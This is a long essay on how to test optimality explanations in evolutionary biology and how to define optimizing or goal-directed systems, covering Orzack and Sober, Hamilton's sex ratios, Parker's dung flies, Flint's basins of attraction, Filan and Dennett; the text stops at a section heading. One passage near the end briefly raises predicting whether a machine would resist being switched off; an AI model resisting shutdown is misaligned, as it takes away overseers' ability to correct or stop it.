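Sometimes a trait spreads by chance. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) gives the usual rule that selection hardly matters if 2Ns is much less than 1, where N is the effective population size and s is the trait's fitness advantage. If the advantage is one in 10,000, chance determines whether the trait spreads in a population of 100 (2Ns = 0.02), but selection does in a population of a million (2Ns = 200).

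Selection can also fail to produce the best trait because of how inheritance works. In parts of Africa with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with two copies or none. But when two people with one copy have children, on average only half of the children also have exactly one, so even strong selection can't give everyone the best combination.

Many traits are by-products of others. Blood is red because hemoglobin is red, so the color doesn't need a use to explain it. Gould and Lewontin thought the human chin was also a by-product, resulting from the way two regions of the jaw grow. If they were right, asking what the chin is for mistakenly treats it as a separate trait because it has a name.

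A by-product may acquire a use later, as the spandrels in the paper's title illustrate. These are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St. Mark's in Venice. They are a by-product of resting a dome on arches, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect built the arches to provide the triangles. Charles Darwin gave a biological example. The gaps between the bones of a baby's skull let the head change shape during birth, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too, so the gaps probably did not evolve for that purpose.

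These alternatives can also turn into just-so stories. Orzack and Sober point out that stories without selection are as easy to invent as stories with it, so if adaptationism is untestable, the view that many causes matter is untestable too.

### Inside an optimality model

John Maynard Smith had already replied to the charge of untestability in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He observed that if anything were possible, the best animal would live forever, escape every predator and lay eggs at an infinite rate. A model therefore needs a strategy set, which lists the options, and constraints, which define the benefits and drawbacks of each option. It also needs a currency, the quantity used to rank the options, and an assumption about inheritance.

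Suppose a honeybee can collect a small load of nectar or a large one. The small load provides 20 joules, and collecting it uses 2 joules and takes 100 seconds. The large load provides 50 joules, but collecting it uses 8, because a heavy bee works harder, and takes 200 seconds. If the bee maximizes net energy per second, it should collect the large load, which yields 0.21 joules per second rather than 0.18. If it maximizes net energy per joule used, it should collect the small load, which yields 9 joules per joule used rather than 5.25. Paul Schmid-Hempel and colleagues found in 1985 that real honeybees often fly home with partly filled crops, and that energy per joule used explained this better than energy per second.

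A skeptic could say that the researchers replaced the currency because the first one failed. That criticism would be fair if they had run a single experiment with two possible loads, since one of the currencies was bound to fit. It is less fair if the new currency also predicts how the load changes when the flowers are farther apart, which they also tested.

The other parts of the model can be adjusted just as freely. We can leave an option out of the strategy set if the animal would have done better to choose it, or add a constraint such as a danger that nobody has measured. If we add constraints until only the observed behavior is possible, that behavior is optimal under every currency because there are no alternatives. The result is as trivial as it would be with an indicator utility function, even though the target hasn't changed.

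A common currency limits such adjustments. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, compare actions by reproductive value, roughly the number of descendants an animal can still expect to leave. If a bird gives up food to avoid hawks, we have to estimate what food and safety are each worth in descendants, rather than choose whatever exchange rate makes the bird's behaviour optimal.

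### Sons and daughters in a fly pupa

W. D. Hamilton's 1967 theory of sex ratios has very little room for adjustment. Some wasps lay their eggs in fly pupae. The sons mate with the females that hatch beside them, and then the females fly away. If one mother lays all the eggs, her sons compete only with each other, so she should produce just enough of them to fertilize her daughters. If several mothers share the pupa, each mother's sons can also mate with the other mothers' daughters, so extra sons become worthwhile.

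Let n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs. One mother makes a fraction x of hers male, and the others a fraction r. She gains from her daughters, and from her sons' share of the matings with all the daughters in the pupa:

W = (1 − x) + x · [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] ÷ [x + (n − 1)r]

The fraction r is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, no mother gains by choosing a different x. Setting the slope of W to zero at x = r gives

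r = (n − 1) ÷ 2n.

The predicted share of males is therefore 0 for one mother, 0.25 for two, 0.4 for five and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of mothers grows.

The claim about sex ratios is that no mother can do better given what the others do. It doesn't mean that the wasps in the pupa maximize anything together. Two mothers would have more daughters between them if both produced fewer sons, but then either could gain by producing a few more sons. Metz (2008) shows more generally that selection can be treated as pure optimization only when a population affects its own environment in particularly simple ways.

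John Werren tested the idea in 1980 on the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, using mothers that laid unequal numbers of eggs. A second wasp sometimes lays eggs in a pupa that already contains another wasp's. When only one mother had used the pupa, about 9 percent of the offspring were male. If the first wasp's brood has that share of sons, Hamilton's reasoning implies that the second wasp should lay only sons when she lays a tenth as many eggs as the first, 34 percent sons when she lays half as many, and 21 percent when she lays the same number. Werren's wasps followed this trend, laying mostly sons in the relatively small broods and a much lower share of sons in the large ones.

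It is hard to say how well the wasps followed the predictions. Orzack and Sober collected verdicts on the same data. According to one book, the wasps met the predictions with "incredible precision". Another draws attention to the close fit, next to a graph that omits some of the worst-fitting points. A third author saw "a great deal of scatter". None of them had said beforehand how much scatter would be too much.

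Even the prediction for a lone mother is ambiguous. If the formula predicts exactly zero males, a single son refutes it, and a standard test of fit gives an infinite discrepancy. If "zero" means just enough sons to fertilize the daughters, a few sons are consistent with it. The second reading is more sensible, since a mother gains little from daughters without mates, but researchers should specify how many sons are enough before counting them. Changes to the model are less suspicious when they rest on independent facts. Hamilton later lowered the predicted proportion of males for two mothers from 0.25 to about 0.21 to account for how wasps inherit their genes, which geneticists already knew about independently of sex-ratio data.

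Fig wasps have a similar life cycle. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes work by Herre, Machado and West, who found that the theory usually predicts the right direction for these wasps but seldom the right numbers. They argue that we can't draw conclusions from either result without also testing the model's assumptions, such as that brothers compete for the same females.

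### Forty-one minutes

Male yellow dung flies look for females on and around fresh cowpats. The longer a male copulates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilizes, because his sperm replaces that of earlier males. But each minute adds less than the one before, and he could be looking for another female. Geoffrey Parker supposed that males maximize the eggs they fertilize per minute:

rate = P(t) ÷ (156 + t)

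Here P(t) is the share of the eggs that a male fertilizes by copulating for t minutes, and 156 is the average number of minutes he spends finding a female and guarding her while she lays. To measure P, Parker sterilized some males with radiation. The eggs they fertilized failed to hatch, so he could tell which male had fertilized which eggs. The rate was highest at 41 minutes, and the flies copulated for about 36 minutes on average.

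Parker had watched the flies before he calculated the optimum, so he didn't predict their behavior in the ordinary sense. But he got P from eggs and the 156 minutes from the time spent searching and guarding, and he couldn't adjust either to fit the answer. An observer who chose the target afterwards would have picked one that gave the observed 36 minutes.

The five-minute difference may matter very little to the flies. If we assume the curve P(t) = 1 − e^(−kt) and choose k so that the best time is 41 minutes, a male who stops at 36 lowers his fertilization rate by only about half a percent. With the same curve, the best time would be about 50 minutes if searching and guarding took twice as long. Studying a population in which females are harder to find would therefore test the model better than further debate about the five minutes.

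A mismatch like this can mean that the model left something out, or that the flies are not optimal. Maynard Smith argued in 1978 that testing a model tests its particular assumptions about currency, constraints and heredity, not whether nature optimizes. He and Parker defended the same view in 1990. Biologists who hold it take optimality as given and treat the five-minute difference as a sign that the model omitted something, perhaps the risk that a rival will interrupt or the danger of long copulations.

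That is a reasonable way to find out what flies have to cope with, but it means the successes can't show that animals are optimal, because a result of 41 minutes could not have supported optimality unless 36 minutes would have counted against it.

### Orzack and Sober's test

Orzack and Sober wanted optimality itself to be at risk. They distinguish three claims about a trait:

- (U) Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
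- (I) Natural selection was an important cause.
- (O) Natural selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is locally optimal.

A locally optimal trait is better than the alternatives that were available to that kind of organism, so the absence of elephants that fly away from lions doesn't count against local optimality. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the claim that (O) is true of most traits above the level of molecules, so a few exceptions would not refute it, but many would.

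To establish (O) for a trait, biologists start with a model in which selection is the only force. The model's numerical predictions must fit the data by a statistical standard. If only the predicted direction is right, as with the fig wasps, the result supports (I) at best. Adding other forces, such as drift, must not make the model much more accurate. Individuals must also fit the model equally well. For example, if the best strategy is to do one thing 40 percent of the time, a population in which 40 percent of the animals always do it and the rest never do has the right average, but no animal follows the strategy.

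Orzack and Sober's best example is a digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female either digs a nest or enters one that another wasp has dug, and she makes about a dozen such decisions in her six weeks as an adult. Jane Brockmann, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins first tried a model in which the options were founding a nest and joining another female. When it failed, they changed the options to digging and entering, which includes moving into an abandoned nest. The new model fitted data from wasps in New Hampshire. If the model were correct, chance alone would produce a discrepancy between prediction and data at least as large as the observed one about 44 percent of the time. The females also didn't differ significantly in how they mixed the two behaviors, so Orzack and Sober accepted (O).

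Gould and Lewontin had complained about exactly this practice of changing the strategy set after a failure. But the second model could also fail. It did when the researchers applied it to wasps in Michigan, and they reported both results.

Such thorough studies are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* reports that Orzack and Sober searched extensively and found only four analyses that met their requirements, which is far too few to support a conclusion about most traits.

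In *Testing Adaptationism*, a reply first published in 1996, Brandon and Rausher (2017) consider both the definition of adaptationism and the test seriously flawed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one of their objections is that local optimality is a separate claim from the importance of selection. This seems right. The sickle-cell gene could be exactly as common as selection predicts while many people lack the best combination of gene copies, so a failure of local optimality doesn't show that selection was weak. The encyclopedia also cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's worry about comparing models. A model with drift and constraints has more numbers to adjust than one with selection alone, so it will usually fit better even if the extra forces did nothing.

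There is also no agreed list of traits to sample from. If the chin counts as a trait, the left half of the chin might too, so what is true of "most traits" can depend on how one divides the organism.

Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, thinks that the test misses what most biologists are doing. She says they rarely make what she calls the strong use of an optimality model, which treats selection as the only important influence on the outcome. In the weak use, the model only has to represent selection's part correctly, and other causes may also have mattered. Parker's model might describe how selection acts on dung flies even if something else accounts for the five minutes. But then we need evidence about selection that doesn't depend on the flies reaching the optimum.

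The disagreement is partly about what adaptationism is. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith 2001) distinguishes the claim that selection explains most of what evolution produces, the view that apparent design is the most important thing for biologists to explain, and the advice to look for adaptations first. Data on wasps could refute only the first. The advice could be good even if most traits turned out to be by-products, as long as looking for uses was the quickest way to discover that.

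### Dennett on San Marco

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended that kind of search in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that biologists have to work like engineers who take apart a rival company's machine and ask what each piece is for. In his view, they can't do without adaptationist reasoning, because they can't recognize a by-product without some idea of what the useful parts are doing. He thought that bad stories called for better tests, and that good adaptationists had always looked out for by-products.

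He also disputed the spandrel example itself. The triangles in St. Mark's are actually pendentives, and architects have other ways of resting a round dome on a square of arches. He thought the builders chose smooth, curved surfaces because they were good for mosaics. If so, the paper's main example of a by-product was designed to display mosaics.

Both sides can be partly right about the building. Once the architect had decided on a dome over four arches, something had to fill the corners, but it didn't have to be a pendentive. Whether the pendentives count as a by-product depends on which alternatives we compare them with, and a biologist makes the same choice when writing down a strategy set.

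Dennett's general argument is convincing as advice about where to start, but it doesn't help with Barash's bluebird study. Barash proposed a use for the birds' behavior without doing the easy experiment that could have ruled it out.

### Why people like these explanations

In December 2025, the network scientist Petter Holme argued in *The eureka fallacy of optimization* that the habit goes well beyond biology. People learn from early childhood to explain things by goals, so an explanation by optimization feels satisfying and meets less resistance than it should. Holme gives the example of agreeing to mentor a young academic at another university. He agreed because he was asked when he wasn't too busy and it is the sort of thing he does, not because he wanted favors or a better reputation. He imagines a theorist who replies that he was following a norm, which evolved to help people balance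 their commitments. The theorist has switched from explaining a decision that took seconds to explaining a process that took years, and can still call it "optimization" because the explanation has become much vaguer.

Holme also recalls a dispute about Zipf's law, a regularity in how often people use different words. Benoit Mandelbrot derived it by assuming that language is efficient. Herbert Simon got similar distributions from a random growth process with no goal. Orzack and Sober mention a similar case in genetics, where models with and without selection lead to the same distribution. In such cases even a perfect fit is no evidence of optimization. Holme concludes that anyone who explains something as optimization has to show that optimization is happening, not just that assuming it would explain the facts.

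### What would refute an optimality claim

No observation could refute the claim that dung flies are optimal, because it doesn't specify what they optimize or what else they could do. But the claim that they copulate for the time that maximizes eggs fertilized per minute, given this curve and 156 minutes between matings, is false if they stop at 20 minutes. The currency can still be a guess. If we use the copulation times to choose the currency, the options or the constraints, though, we need to test the finished model on other flies.

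We also need to decide how close is close enough, and to count the models we have tried. Suppose we accept any prediction within 5 minutes of the truth, and a worthless model is equally likely to predict anything in a range of 100 minutes. It then has about a 10 percent chance of success. If a biologist tries seven worthless models, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52,

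so a success after seven attempts tells us little, even if the published paper describes only the last one.

A good fit to one number may also have some other cause. A male dung fly could copulate for about 40 minutes because that is how long his sperm takes to transfer. If so, he should take just as long where females are scarce, whereas Parker's model predicts that he will take longer there. Biologists needn't give up the general idea of optimality because one model fails, but if they would go on replacing failed models forever, they should not describe the ones that fit as evidence that selection optimizes.

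## Reaching the same end from many starting points

A single population of dung flies can fit Parker's model for the wrong reason, so it helps to compare several. This suggests another reply to the triviality objection. Optimization may be a pattern across many possible runs of a system, including disturbed ones, in which case we can't find it by looking at one run.

### A torpedo, a clock and a gun

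Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose by what an object does, whatever it is made of. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as those that reduce the gap between the current state and a goal.

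"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behavior. Behavior is active if the object supplies the energy, and active behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Rosenblueth and his colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. But they thought the purpose of a voluntary act was a physiological fact, since someone who picks up a glass of water decides to drink and doesn't decide which muscles to contract.

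Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that only some machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't head for any particular final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error controls the behavior in a way that reduces the error.

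Suppose the torpedo corrects its course once a second by g times its current error. Then

next error = (1 − g) × current error.

With g = 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With g = 2.5, the torpedo overcorrects, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. The paper compares this kind of failure to a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is surely trying to drink, so it is possible to have a goal without reliably reaching it.

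The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), and a reply appeared in the same October issue of *Philosophy of Science*. Taylor noted that, by the paper's definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also noted that the paper never defines "correlation", so the word seems to mean any relation between two things.

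With terms this loose, it is hard to exclude anything. The rock on the hillside counts as behaving whenever a car drives past, though it isn't active. A clockwork toy is active, because its own spring drives it, and it comes to rest at a definite distance from the wall. If that counts as a final condition, the toy has reached its goal, and the clock reaches one when it runs down. In a second paper, Taylor cited the psychologist C. A. Mace, who had argued in 1935 that we can plausibly pick whatever state results as the goal of a process that looks purposeful.

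*Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* is Rosenblueth and Wiener's answer to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. They describe a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down, and ask whether we would analyze its behavior differently if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a human driver. Taylor agreed that they had clarified their position, but thought the basic problems remained. He preferred to explain purposes by beliefs and desires, and pointed out that people can know their own purposes without watching their own behavior.

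The example of the car is better than the definition it is meant to support. We are confident the car is chasing the man because it turns when he turns. If it had hit him once on a straight road, we couldn't have ruled out an accident.

### Plasticity and persistence

In the 1940s the philosopher Richard Braithwaite made this variation the mark of goal-directed behavior. He called behavior plastic if it would reach the goal in a range of circumstances, usually by different routes. He thought explaining behavior by its goal was most useful when we had learned this range from experience and couldn't deduce it from causal laws. For example, we may know that a cat will get to its food from anywhere in the house, even if we can't calculate its steps.

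Suppose two robots stand on a row of numbered tiles. One plays back a tape that moves it left once and then right twice. The other steps toward tile 5 and stops there. If both start on tile 4, both finish on tile 5, so we can't tell them apart from that run alone. But the first robot makes the same movements wherever it starts, so from tiles 3 and 7 it finishes on tiles 4 and 8, while the second robot finishes on tile 5 both times.

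Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), also required that the response fit the circumstances, and that it do so because both depend on some earlier fact. For example, an aircraft's present course determines both where it will be in ten seconds and, through the tracking instruments, where an anti-aircraft gun points. If the aircraft had been on another course, the gun would have pointed where that course led.

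Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, named plasticity and persistence as two signs of goal-directedness. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows him and defines persistence as a thing's tendency to return to its path after a disturbance. Neither sign requires a mind. The book's example is a beetle that steers by polarized light.

The standard counterexamples are a pendulum and a ball in a bowl. From almost any starting point, and after almost any push, friction eventually leaves the pendulum hanging straight down and the ball at the bottom of the bowl. Both are therefore plastic and persistent, but few people think they have goals.

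Nagel tried to exclude them by looking at how a system is organized. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe what happens in a homing torpedo when the target ship moves. The angle of the sound changes, and several parts of the torpedo then interact to turn the rudder. Nagel required the parts that compensate for each other to be independent, in the sense that any combination of their states is possible at a given moment. A torpedo can be off course with its rudder at any angle. But a pendulum of mass m at an angle θ from the vertical always has a restoring force of

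F = −mg sin θ,

where g is now the strength of gravity. Once we know the angle, the force has no freedom left, so it isn't a separate part that responds.

This condition is harder to apply than it looks. Imagine a system that heats or cools a house instantly, in proportion to how far the temperature T is from 20 degrees. If we ignore other flows of heat,

rate of change of T = −k(T − 20),

and a cup of coffee in a room at 20 degrees obeys the same equation. The system's output depends on the temperature just as rigidly as the coffee's heat loss does. Nagel could answer that we can unplug the system, but we can also interrupt the coffee's heat loss with a thermos. A clearer difference appears in winter. When it is 5 degrees outside, a good heating system still keeps the house near 20, but if the room drops to 5 degrees, so does the coffee. Both recover from a change in their own temperature,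 but only the heating system can cope with a change in the surroundings.

Nagel didn't think goals belonged only to living things. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he argued that we can state classical mechanics in the language of ends, using extremal principles, and that physicists' search for stable motions resembles biologists' arguments about persistence. So the ball in the bowl may belong to the same wide class as torpedoes and beetles.

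### Flint's basins

The AI researcher Alex Flint did this in 2020, with a definition that doesn't require independent parts. An optimizing system has a small set of target configurations (states of the whole system) and a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction. The system tends to move from anywhere in the basin into the target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. One reader said the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system in its basin only gives it a new starting point.

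One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It guesses x, then repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). If the multiple is 0.05 and the first guess is 1, the next estimates are 1.20, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 1.8, the program continues with 1.35 and 1.40 and soon recovers. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. But a first guess of −1 leads to −1.41, and a guess of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, so Flint was wrong to say that the basin contains every number the computer can store.

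Flint doesn't divide a system into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. A tree cut down to the stump may grow a new trunk, but no particular part of it controls the growth. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A frictionless pendulum isn't one either, because it never settles at the bottom.

Readers asked about a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Flint replied that its target set is as large as its basin, so its degree of optimization is zero. He suggested comparing the sizes of the two sets, which we can do in bits:

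narrowing = log₂(size of basin ÷ size of target).

This changes the score of our rock on the hillside, which scored 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure when we ranked its actual resting place above the other 1,023. If the rock stays wherever we put it, it reaches that place only by starting there. The basin and the target each contain one place, so the narrowing is log₂ 1 = 0. Adding the other 1,023 places to the target would enlarge the basin just as much, so the score would stay at 0. In contrast, a ball that rolls to the lowest place from any of the 1,024 scores 10 bits.

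So a ball rolling downhill is an optimizing system, though a fragile one. It still reaches the bottom after a push, but a fence across its path would stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence. Flint therefore treats robustness as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. Adding the robot also makes the system easier to break, since changing one bit of the robot's memory could stop it or make it carry the ball uphill. Flint counts whether such a small change can give a system a new target as a separate property, retargetability. We can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial, but we would have to reshape the valley to retarget the ball.

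Billiard balls bouncing around a table come to rest in a different arrangement if we move one of them, so Flint first said that the table was not an optimizing system. A reader then proposed that the target be any arrangement in which all the balls are still, and Flint agreed that the table is an optimizing system in that sense. Both verdicts are correct, because the balls reliably stop, but not reliably in the same places.

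Cooling and decay are a more serious problem, because a hot rock cools to the temperature of the air from almost any starting temperature, and leaves decay whatever shape they begin in. Flint answered that these targets are nearly as large as the basin, because most of the ways to arrange a system's particles are disordered. Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. In about 99.8 percent of the possible arrangements, between 35 and 65 of them are in the left half. A gas that starts entirely on the left will spread out and reach this target, but the narrowing is only about 0.003 bits. Flint likewise called the universe, which is heading for maximum disorder, at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

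Another reader pointed out that the ball comes to rest for the same reason. Its energy spreads into the vibrations of molecules, and there are far more ways for the energy to be spread out than for the ball to keep rolling. To count the ball as optimizing, we have to consider only its position and ignore the heat. Whether a system narrows its possibilities therefore depends on which details we include in its state. For example, including ten useless switches that always reset to "off" would add 10 bits of narrowing. If we may consider only the ball's position, we may presumably consider only the rock's temperature, in which case the rock also counts as optimizing.

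### Bottle caps and livers

On some definitions of optimization, a system optimizes something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan objects that a bottle cap would then be optimizing the amount of water in the bottle, since the water would spill or evaporate without it. Similarly, his liver would be optimizing his bank balance, because he couldn't earn any money without it.

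*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case that fails in the opposite way. Someone is playing the board game Go well. Without the player's knowledge, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and will take over if they vanish or start to play badly. The player's side would be more likely to win if the player vanished, but the player isn't trying to lose.

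Flint's definition handles all three cases better. The water in a closed bottle stays inside, but a drop placed outside doesn't return, so the basin is no larger than the target. The Go player adapts his moves to his opponent's and usually wins, at least against weaker players. As for the liver, Flint says a person working to earn money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system. He thinks asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the fuel pump really drives a car.

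One of Filan's readers imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, whose goal is to stay on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in some circumstances, but this one would also stay on when people tried their best to remove it. The reader concluded that a genuine optimizer succeeds in a much wider range of environments, including hostile ones.

Filan instead wants a definition that refers to a system's inner workings. We could then inspect a program for optimization before running it, which would be safer if the program might be dangerous. With Flint's definition, we have to run the program from many starting points or understand it well enough to predict what it would do. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed the kind of definition he wanted.

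### What chemists mean by "in order to"

Scientists already use the language of goals for things that robustly converge. *Robust Processes and Teleological Language* (Birch, 2012) looks at how chemistry textbooks describe alkyl migrations. In these reactions, a group of atoms moves from one carbon atom to another within a carbocation, a positively charged molecule, which then becomes more stable. One textbook states that this happens "in order to make a carbocation more stable". Chemists don't believe that molecules have goals, so what does the phrase add?

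Birch answers with the example of a ball dropped on an uneven surface. If the center is the lowest point and the surface is smooth enough for the ball to get there from nearly anywhere, we can explain why it came to rest in the center without knowing where it landed. A ball that lands at a corner may fall off the edge, but a few exceptions don't invalidate the explanation. If the surface is full of dips, however, we need to know where the ball landed to explain where it came to rest.

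Chemists can't follow the history of each molecule either, so they calculate the energy of its possible shapes and show that it would reach the most stable one from any likely starting shape. On this account, "in order to" is shorthand for such an explanation. It means that the new shape is stable and that the difference in stability drove the change. Biochemists similarly write that proteins fold to minimize energy. They can justify this because the energy surface is shaped like a funnel, with few dips in which a protein might get stuck.

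Biologists also use the phrase "in order to", as in one article's claim that self-sacrifice evolved in ants in order to minimize the risk of spreading disease. If this is shorthand for the same kind of explanation, it implies that natural selection would have led to self-sacrifice from many starting points. That is a strong claim, and the giant panda's thumb shows how such a claim can fail. The thumb is an enlarged wrist bone that strips bamboo quite well, so we can reasonably call that its function. But a true digit might have worked better, and pandas couldn't evolve one from where they started. Birch therefore denies that the thumb evolved in order to strip bamboo as efficiently as possible, and suspects that the phrase suits chemistry better than biology.

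This result is odd if robust convergence is a sign of goals, since most people would sooner attribute a goal to a panda than to a molecule. It makes more sense if convergence and having goals are different things.

### What passes the test

The history indicator, which assigns 1 to what happened and 0 to everything else, fails this test. Suppose the robot that twitches three times has produced LRR, and we make that sequence its target. We run it again, but force the first twitch to the right. Nothing the robot does afterwards can turn the sequence into LRR. Any target that specifies every step fails for the same reason, because changing one step is enough to miss it.

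The policy indicator, which rewards whatever the system would do in each situation, still fits the system's behavior after a disturbance. But under this indicator, every resting place is a target for a rock that stays wherever we put it, so its many starting points don't lead to a smaller set of end points.

We can still choose a target after watching the system, but the run we used to choose it doesn't count as evidence. If a coin-flipping robot produces LRR and we make that the target, the next run has a one in eight chance of matching by luck. The chance that n further runs all match by luck is one in 8ⁿ, or 3n bits. The runs also need to start from different points, because if they all started from the same one, a robot playing back a tape would match every time.

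However, anything that settles meets the definition. One of Flint's readers listed a leaf that yellows as it dries and a knife that dulls with use, and thought that a definition covering such things was too broad. But the definition still has content, because the claim that a blade tends toward dullness can be false. A beaver's front teeth, for example, sharpen themselves as they wear.

Flint made the class of optimizing systems broad on purpose. He wanted to get away from the picture of an agent acting on an object, and to include things like trees that aren't goal-directed agents. His definition seems sufficient to answer the triviality objection, but it is less useful for predicting whether a machine will resist being switched off. A ball in a valley and a robot that persistently pursues a goal are both optimizing systems, so predicting resistance also requires knowing which disturbances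 the machine corrects, and whether an attempt to switch it off is one of them.

People who want to single out goal-directed behavior usually add further conditions. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors, but also require a system to start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it when something interferes, and end it suitably, for instance by registering success or giving up. A ball does none of this, but we would also need to know what counts as registering success for a bacterium or a thermostat.

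Flint's definition may also be too narrow. One reader described a machine whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which has no goal once somebody has moved a piece. It may guard the board vigorously, but it never restores the position, so its target seems to be as large as its basin. We could answer that the basin, unlike the target, includes situations in which a thief is approaching. Another reader's example is harder to accommodate, because it involves a program that solves x² = 2 by algebra. This program gets the same root as Flint's, but it goes straight to the answer, so there is no running estimate to disturb.

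## Predictive usefulness and the intentional stance

A program that solves x² = 2 by algebra has no running estimate for us to disturb, but anyone who knows what the program is for can predict its answer without knowing how it works. This suggests another reply to the triviality objection, which is that we should attribute a target to a system only if the target helps us predict what the system will do.

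### Three ways to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what things will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, what a thing is made of and what acts on it to predict what it will do. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, even if we don't know whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. But if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, we have to go back to the physical stance.

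When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Suppose we overhear a woman on the phone asking her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour. We can predict that a car will soon stop outside her house with two people and a bottle in it. To predict this from the physical stance, we would have to trace the car through every intersection on the way.

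Dennett restricts which beliefs and wants we can attribute to an agent. We start by assuming that it believes the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available, and that it wants ordinary things like food and comfort. If we attribute a false belief or a self-destructive want, we have to explain how the agent came to have it. We had no such explanation for the man who burned his $10 bills to protect his savings.

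The intentional stance works on people, most other mammals and chess computers, and to some extent on clams and thermostats. An electrician even used it to protect Dennett's water pump from lightning. He said that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

### The lectern

If the strategy works a little even on lightning, it may not exclude anything. Dennett raised this problem using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, which is what it does. Dennett calls something that the intentional stance predicts well an intentional system, and he wrote that if the lectern is one, "anything at all is".

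He answered that the lectern's supposed beliefs and desires don't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. We knew it would stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

The same answer applies to indicator functions. The predictive leverage of a target is how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues the target. A post-hoc indicator has no leverage, because we have to know the behavior before we can write the indicator. If the twitching robot has produced LRR, we can write an indicator for those three twitches, but it doesn't help us predict the fourth. To include the fourth, we must either wait for it or guess, and a guess is a real prediction that may be wrong.

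### Kasparov against Mr. G

A target can help us predict a result even if it doesn't help us predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov play chess against Mr. G, a grandmaster who isn't in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict either player's moves. He can only guess the move that looks strongest to him, so in a given position he would make the same guess for both players. But he believes Kasparov is the better player, so he expects Kasparov to win.

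He expects the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won. This prediction allows an enormous number of positions but also rules out an enormous number. As with the friend who drives him to the airport, he can make the prediction because he knows the person's goal and trusts their ability to reach it.

Some readers thought this was nothing special. One pointed out that we can't predict a pinball's path off the bumpers either, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another, in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, gave the example of a fair coin. We can't predict any single flip, but there is about a 96 percent chance that 100 flips will include 40 to 60 heads. Neither the pinball nor the coin seems to have a goal.

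One reply was that we can predict the pinball's final position from the chances of its bouncing left or right at each bumper, and the same is true of the coin. Assuming a goal adds nothing to these predictions. But Yudkowsky couldn't predict the winner from his probabilities for Kasparov's individual moves, since he assigns the same probabilities to Mr. G's. He also needs to know that Kasparov is trying to win and is better at it.

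The reply is right about Yudkowsky but not about every predictor. Someone who knew how likely Kasparov and Mr. G were to make each move in every position could calculate that Kasparov usually wins, without assuming that he wants to. So how much it helps to assume a goal depends on what else the predictor knows.

### A hundred temperature readings

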